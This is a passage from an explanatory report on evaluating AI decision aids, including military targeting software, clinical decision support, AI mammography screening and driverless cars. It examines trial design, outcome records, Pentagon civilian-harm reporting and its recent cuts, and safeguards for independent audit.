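| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went to hospital | 14 | 17 |

The failure rate was slightly higher with AI. Every clinic supplied patients to both groups, but the proportions varied widely. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial found no clear effect. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result even with 103 clinicians, so a lottery among six military units could easily produce a misleading result.

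In the same trial, however, the panel rated 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and the treatment plan were more than 70 percent higher with AI. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 percent of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of these cases and ignored it in 23 percent. In 72 percent, the panel thought the clinician's choice about how far to follow the advice was unjustified.

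Reviewers saw an improvement that did not clearly show up in patients' outcomes. One reason may be that few patients fail treatment, and the trial was large enough to detect only a halving of that rate. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. The reviewers may also have been partly grading the software's own text, since clinicians could copy its suggestions into their notes. Both explanations may be right, and the trial can't separate them.

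A test of a targeting aid involves the same choice of measure. Reviewers' ratings can detect an improvement with far fewer cases, but reviewers may give higher ratings to a target file because it is well written. Counts of dead and injured civilians measure what people care about, but detecting an improvement in them takes many more strikes. A test should report both, since ratings alone do not show that fewer civilians are harmed.

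### AI in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each breast scan, was large enough to measure an outcome in patients. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual two readers or to screening supported by software, HealthDay (2026) reports. The software scored the risk of cancer on each scan, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it, according to Lund University. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

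An earlier analysis found that screening with AI detected 29 percent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Detecting more cancers does not necessarily benefit patients, because some of those cancers might never have made a woman ill. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

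Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next scheduled screening, largely solve the problem of selective labels. If a radiologist clears a scan and misses a serious cancer, the cancer will usually become apparent later. The decision to do nothing therefore has a visible outcome, unlike the decision to refuse a loan or a strike. The count of interval cancers also doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion of how well the radiologist read the scan.

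There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. According to epocrates, screening detected 73.8 percent of cancers in the group without AI and a larger share in the AI group, and the rate of correct all-clears was 98.5 percent in both.

ecancer reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12 percent, which is too strong. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. With numbers that small, the true effect could be anything from about a third fewer to nearly a fifth more. The researchers had set out to test a more modest claim, that the result with AI was not worse than the usual practice by more than a margin fixed in advance, and the trial supported it.

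That claim is valuable because the comparison was with two human readers, a well-staffed alternative. Armed forces similarly claim that a small team with Maven can replace a much larger one. They could test this by giving some targeting teams the aid and a smaller staff, leaving others fully staffed without it, and stating beforehand how much additional civilian harm would count as failure.

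## When the deployer also keeps the outcome record

An armed force could run a well-designed trial of an AI decision aid and still get the answer it wanted if its own staff decided afterwards which strikes had harmed civilians. In the Kenyan clinics, doctors judged patients' outcomes without knowing which patients had been treated with AI, but in most wars the force that carried out a strike also judges whether it harmed civilians.

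### More than a biased reporter

A deployer that controls the outcome record has much more power over the evidence than an official or a pilot with a stake in the result. It decides which reports its staff investigate, who counts as a civilian, what the public may read, and when to stop counting. The official or pilot gives one slanted account, which readers can compare with others.

Even the choice of which totals to publish can hide how often a deployer rejects reports of harm. Between 2014 and 2020, non-governmental organisations passed 2,531 reports of civilian casualties to the coalition fighting ISIS, according to the Department of War's annual report for 2020. The coalition accepted 351 and was still assessing 120. It had closed the other 2,060 as either duplicates or not credible, but it didn't separate the two, so outsiders can't tell how often it judged a new report not credible.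 It accepted 15 percent of the distinct reports it finished assessing if none of the closed reports were duplicates, and 25 percent if half were.

A deployer that keeps the record can also damage it unintentionally. In the same document, the Pentagon added about 50 deaths from 2017 and 2018 that it had "inadvertently" left out of earlier editions. It later issued an addendum to correct the pages where it had added them. This looks more like disorder than concealment, and Airwars calls the United States one of the only countries whose military reports publicly on the people it has killed.

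### A claim that no result can contradict

Suppose a command says that its aid spares civilians. If its own record lists few harmful strikes, it cites the record. If outsiders report many deaths, it says they lack its flight logs and video, and when asked to investigate those deaths, it says it doesn't have the staff. Each answer may be reasonable, but together they mean that no result could count against the claim.

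A shortage of investigators alone can make an AI aid appear to reduce harm. Suppose a force has one investigator, who can finish 12 assessments a year and finds harm in half of them. The force will record six harmful strikes a year, whether the true number is 50 or 500. If an AI aid lets it increase its strikes from 500 a year to 5,000, the recorded rate of harm falls from 1.2 percent to 0.12 percent. Each strike appears ten times safer, but the six cases measure only how much one investigator can do in a year.

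In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, dismissed reports of civilian casualties in Iran and said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). Without the means to corroborate such reports, the command couldn't refute them, so Cooper had little basis for dismissing them.

Cooper's statement also implies that Central Command doesn't know its own error rate. It may not be deceiving anyone, but the officers who could fix a fault may never hear about it. Investigators interviewed service members about the strike on the school in Minab, but Central Command "locked down" what they learned, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. Only a few officers could read it, although commanders still bombing Iran might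 have used it.

CNN's sources disagreed about why nobody had ordered the usual intelligence review of that strike. One said the review couldn't run alongside the separate inquiry by a general from outside the command. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them. The administration later fired the agency's director. The innocent explanation may be right for Minab, but analysts who saw their director fired have a reason not to begin an assessment nobody has requested.

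In March 2024, before Trump returned to office, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures to show whether its plan for reducing civilian harm was having any effect. The Pentagon did not agree, according to the Department of War Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog.

### What the United States cut in 2025 and 2026

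The August 2022 plan had 133 actions under 11 objectives. The Inspector General found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. Then two senior officials separately proposed that the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, abolish or greatly shrink the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the office that trained and advised commands on preventing civilian harm. The Army also wanted to drop the plan and the department's written policy. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but officials had long been acting as if he had. By March 2025, one command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff and duties.

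| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 staff | 9 staff |
| Central Command's civilian harm team | 10 people | 1 person |
| Committee overseeing the plan | 7 meetings in two years | None between December 2024 and September 2025 |
| Database of civilian harm | Due in October 2025 | Army stopped the funding |
| Africa Command's casualty estimates | Published | Withheld since 2025 |

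The Department of War (2026) confirmed in the Center's annual report that the Center had been cut to nine people, and noted that some commands had kept part of their staff. Officials told The Intercept that those nine may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. One official said the Center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes from the 2025 campaign in Yemen.

The database may be the most serious loss for anyone who wants to test an aid. It would have stored reports from every command in one standard format, and it had passed three of five trial releases when funding stopped. According to the Inspector General, the Center needed the database for three of its nine legally required tasks.

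Africa Command still announces how many strikes it carries out in Somalia. It carried out at least 124 in 2025, about twice the previous record of 63, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Without a count of harm, these figures can show that the campaign has grown but not whether the strikes have become safer. The count may also be incomplete. The Guardian found that aircraft from the United Arab Emirates, flying from a base that hosts American officers, had carried out undeclared strikes in the north that apparently killed civilians.

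Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had no way to receive outside reports. Airwars discovered this when it tried to send evidence of civilian deaths from the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026. The Pentagon told it to write to the Center instead. In the annual report for 2025, Southern Command found no incidents of civilian harm in its region. That finding means little if people had nowhere to send a report, even apart from the dispute over who was a civilian on the boats Southern Command attacked.

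The department says it is obeying the law because it has appointed the senior official the law requires and the Center still has full-time staff. The Inspector General replied that the law also gives both of them duties, and warned that the department may not be able to carry these out. The Inspector General could not check everything because officials refused to let its inspectors watch a committee meeting or use the software that tracked the plan's progress.

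Just Security reports doubts about the Inspector General's independence, since the administration suddenly dismissed the previous one and the successor has ties to the administration. If anything, this makes the criticism of the cuts more believable, because an inspector who wanted to please the administration would have had little reason to publish it. The inspectors also found problems that predated the cuts. The oversight committee took until December 2024 to decide who was responsible for each action, and commands struggled to hire qualified people.

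### Using AI to check for civilian harm

While the Pentagon cut these jobs, it used more AI for the same work. The Center used Maven to develop a tool that gives commands more complete information about the civilians in an area, which one defence official called a "better layer of protection". It also built the assistant that sped up civilian assessments in an Army exercise, and several other Army units have asked for it.

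These tools may well save lives, but a check is less useful when it relies on the same data as the decision it is checking. Suppose planners overlook 10 percent of the schools near their targets, and a reviewer also overlooks 10 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one school in a hundred. If both rely on the same old database, they will miss the same ten. A force that automates its reviews therefore has a greater need for an outcome record from another source.

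### What the reporting law requires

A 2017 law requires the Pentagon to report by 1 May each year on the civilians it killed and injured in the previous year. The report must list every operation "confirmed, or reasonably suspected" to have caused civilian casualties, with its date, place and type, and the numbers of civilians and enemy fighters killed and injured. It must also explain why the Pentagon's figures differ from those of outside groups. Congress has strengthened the law several times, as CIVIC's *Reference Guide* sets out. A 2022 amendment also requires the justification for each strike, separate figures for men, women and children, and details of any interviews or site visits.

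On 10 August 2026, the Pentagon sent Congress its civilian casualties report for 2025, more than three months late (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The law requires it to publish the report the same day. Journalists obtained a copy almost immediately, but the Pentagon did not publish the report until late August (Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn, 2026, *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*).

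The published version still contains the contradictory death tolls for the strike on Saada, and it has no separate figures for men, women and children. The Department of War justifies all three of the listed Yemen strikes with the same sentence, about "strike authorities against a declared hostile force". The department also decided in each case that a condolence payment was not appropriate, and gave no reason.

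The reports also omit enemy deaths. The Pentagon explained in the 2020 edition that it doesn't keep a running total, because body counts in the Vietnam War proved misleading. That is a respectable reason, but without a total, nobody can use these reports to calculate civilian deaths per fighter killed.

The most important gap arises because Congress asked the Pentagon to list operations "reasonably suspected" of harming civilians, but the Pentagon lists only those that pass its stricter "more likely than not" test. It gives no dates, places or reported deaths for the 15 Yemen incidents it was still assessing, though some of them probably meet Congress's standard.

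The low cost estimate for the document's 2025 edition is weak evidence that the Pentagon put little work into assessing the three Yemen strikes. The Department of War puts the cost of preparing that edition at about $2,450, compared with $37,400 for the edition it produced in 2019. But the newer estimate is dated 4 April 2025, before any of the strikes had happened, so it can't accurately reflect the work of assessing them.

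Even if the Pentagon complied fully, nobody could use these reports to test an AI aid. The law only requires it to report operations that harmed civilians, so readers can't calculate a harm rate. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to say whether software influenced a strike, and it doesn't provide for an outside audit. A bill described by Senator Warren's office would require a senior Pentagon official to review the investigations and certify each annual report. That official might have caught the contradiction over Saada, but would still work for the Secretary whose forces carried out the strikes.

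### Which data need to be secret

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. If a force published the intelligence behind a target, the enemy might work out who had supplied it. If it published what its software can and can't recognise, fighters could learn to hide from it, or to make a bus look like a missile launcher. Facts that seem harmless on their own can also reveal secrets when combined. For example, someone with a list of every strike that used the aid could compare the locations and guess what the software had detected.

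These reasons apply to some parts of the record much more than to others.

| Data | What an enemy could learn | Who could safely see it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikes, and how many used the aid | Very little | The public, every quarter |
| Date and place of each strike | Little, because the people there already know | The public, after a short delay |
| Number of civilians killed | Almost nothing about how the force works | The public, on a fixed date |
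| Intelligence behind each target | Who or what gave the target away | Auditors with security clearance |
| What the software displayed | How to hide from it or deceive it | Auditors with security clearance |

The force's past practice supports releasing the first three kinds of data. During the war against ISIS, the coalition published monthly reports giving the date and place of each alleged incident, whether its staff had accepted it, and, if not, the general reason. Africa Command also used to publish its casualty estimates. If either practice had endangered troops, the commands could have cited examples when they stopped, but DeCamp mentions no explanation from Africa Command.

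Withholding American figures on civilian deaths mainly leaves readers with no count to compare with the enemy's. The enemy does use these deaths as propaganda, as a general might object, but it can do so without the American figures.

Secrecy can also go well beyond what is needed to keep information from the enemy. CNN's sources said the Pentagon and Central Command had restricted even basic planning details that the services used to share with one another. Keeping information from American officers helps deceive Iran only if one of them would have leaked it, and it makes learning from a mistake harder for those officers.

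### How outsiders check driverless cars

Like Palantir, makers of driverless cars claim that their software makes fewer harmful errors than people do. Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent, also stands to gain if the claim is accepted, but unlike in Palantir's case, people outside the company keep much of the evidence.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid a report by handing control to a person at the last moment. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those involving a death or an airbag going off. They report less serious crashes monthly if the damage is above $1,000. NHTSA publishes the reports, though a company can ask it to withhold some details as business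 secrets.

Waymo's researchers base their human baseline on crashes that the police recorded in the same areas. They leave out motorways if Waymo's cars didn't use them, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drove most. They compare the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles. In a 2025 paper in Traffic Injury Prevention, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo studied 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than the human baseline, with a 95 percent interval from 39 to 99 percent. By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million such miles and put the reduction at 91 percent.

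This comparison has an unequal undercount. Waymo must report even fairly minor crashes, while many human drivers exchange phone numbers and never call the police. NHTSA has estimated that the police never hear about 32 percent of crashes with injuries and 60 percent of those with only damage. Waymo's researchers therefore raise the human rate for injury crashes:

corrected human rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − share unreported)

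With 32 percent of human drivers' crashes unreported, correcting for them multiplies the human crash rate by 1.47. The correction makes Waymo look better, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Waymo puts its reduction in crashes with any injury at about 80 percent, and without the correction it would be about 71 percent (0.20 × 1.47 = 0.29). The researchers also compare crashes in which an airbag went off. They make no correction there, because drivers can hardly ignore such a crash and nobody has to judge whether it was serious.

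Insurance claims are a record that neither Waymo nor the police write. People who are injured or whose cars are damaged have a financial reason to file claims, and insurers have a financial reason to check them. A 2024 study by Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared 25.3 million Waymo miles with a human baseline of more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

| Liability claims over 25.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Against Waymo |
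|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 |

Two claims are very few, but even allowing for chance, the reduction in injury claims was probably at least 70 percent. Claims also miss some harm. People settle small bumps privately, and liability claims cover only harm that someone blames on the driver, so they leave out some crashes that a better driver might have avoided. But police reports and insurance claims have different weaknesses, and both suggest a reduction in harm.

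Critics object that Waymo staff wrote or co-wrote these studies and that the company supplies the mileage figures. It also chooses where and when its cars drive. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober taxi driver would be a harder standard. Deaths are also too rare to support many conclusions yet. Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

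Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, used its own cameras to record Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, so Waymo could not decide whether the incidents went on record. Waymo recalled its software that December.

A firm that writes its own crash reports can leave out harm, as Cruise, a rival company, did. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California suspended its permits after officials learned the full story, and Cruise later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. The reporting rule did not prevent the omission, but there was other evidence of what had happened.

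### What carries over to war

An armed force could copy several parts of this system. It already counts its bombs, much as Waymo counts its miles. A regulator outside the chain of command could require a report on every strike that used an aid, with a deadline and a penalty for omissions. Analysts could also measure some outcomes that take little judgement, such as whether a bomb hit a building on the No Strike List, just as Waymo's researchers count airbag deployments.

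Waymo's baseline is much harder to copy. Millions of people drive in the same cities as Waymo, and the police record their crashes regardless of any study. There is no comparable group of human planners bombing the same towns without the aid. Crashes are also accidents, whereas some civilians die in air strikes because a commander accepted their deaths beforehand. A military may also face an enemy that invents civilian deaths or puts missile launchers beside schools, and Waymo has no such opponent.

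Air strikes also have no good equivalent of the police, who can reach a crash in Phoenix within minutes. No neutral investigator can drive to a bombed house in Houthi territory and order the pilot to hand over the video.

A system like insurance claims might be possible, in which an independent fund paid the families of civilians killed by a military force. Relatives would have a reason to report deaths, and the fund's staff would have a reason to check their accounts. Some families would still be unable or afraid to contact the fund, and those living under an armed group might have to hand over the money. The present American system can't serve this purpose because the military itself decides whether to pay and seldom does.

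### Separating the record from the deployer

The deployer has to supply some of the evidence, since nobody else knows which strikes used the aid. Other people can still check a claim about the aid if the deployer can't alter that evidence later or choose which parts they examine. This takes at least four safeguards.

- **Sealed use records.** At the end of each day, the force runs its log of aided and unaided strikes through a program that turns the file into a short code, called a hash. It sends only the code to an outside body. Nobody can reconstruct the log from the code, so it gives away no secrets, but if anyone later changes a single entry, the file will no longer match. A seal can't stop an officer from leaving out a strike on the day itself. Auditors can look for such gaps by comparing the log with the number of bombs that left the stores.

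- **Fixed definitions.** Before the period begins, the force publishes what it will count as a strike, a civilian and a harmful error, and how much evidence it requires. If it changes a definition later, it reports the figures both ways for at least a year. Readers can then see how much of a fall came from the new wording.

- **Independent audit.** People outside the chain of command draw the audit sample and investigate it, with a legal right to see the files and enough money for the fieldwork. The Inspector General's experience shows why the right of access matters. The auditors also need protection from dismissal, or a force could get rid of them after a bad result.

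- **Release on a schedule.** The results come out on a fixed date, finished or not. Cases still under assessment appear in the list with the number of deaths reported in each, so that a backlog can't pass for a low death toll.

If any one of these is missing, the force can get around the others. For example, the general could withhold even a perfect audit, or the force could report on time but choose which strikes to examine.

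Foreign Policy In Focus also proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend an AI system from similar missions until an independent review is complete. This could stop a faulty system from repeating a mistake. But if the deployer decided which evidence was credible, it would have another reason to reject evidence of harm, so the auditors would have to decide instead.

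Congress has tried to enforce rules of this kind with money. In 2021 it held back a quarter of one fund for the Secretary's office until the Pentagon issued an overdue policy on civilian harm. The policy did not appear until December 2023, so the pressure worked slowly at best. Congress could instead bar the Pentagon from buying more of a targeting aid until it releases the harm figures for the strikes that already used it. This narrower condition might work better because it would affect the people who want the software.
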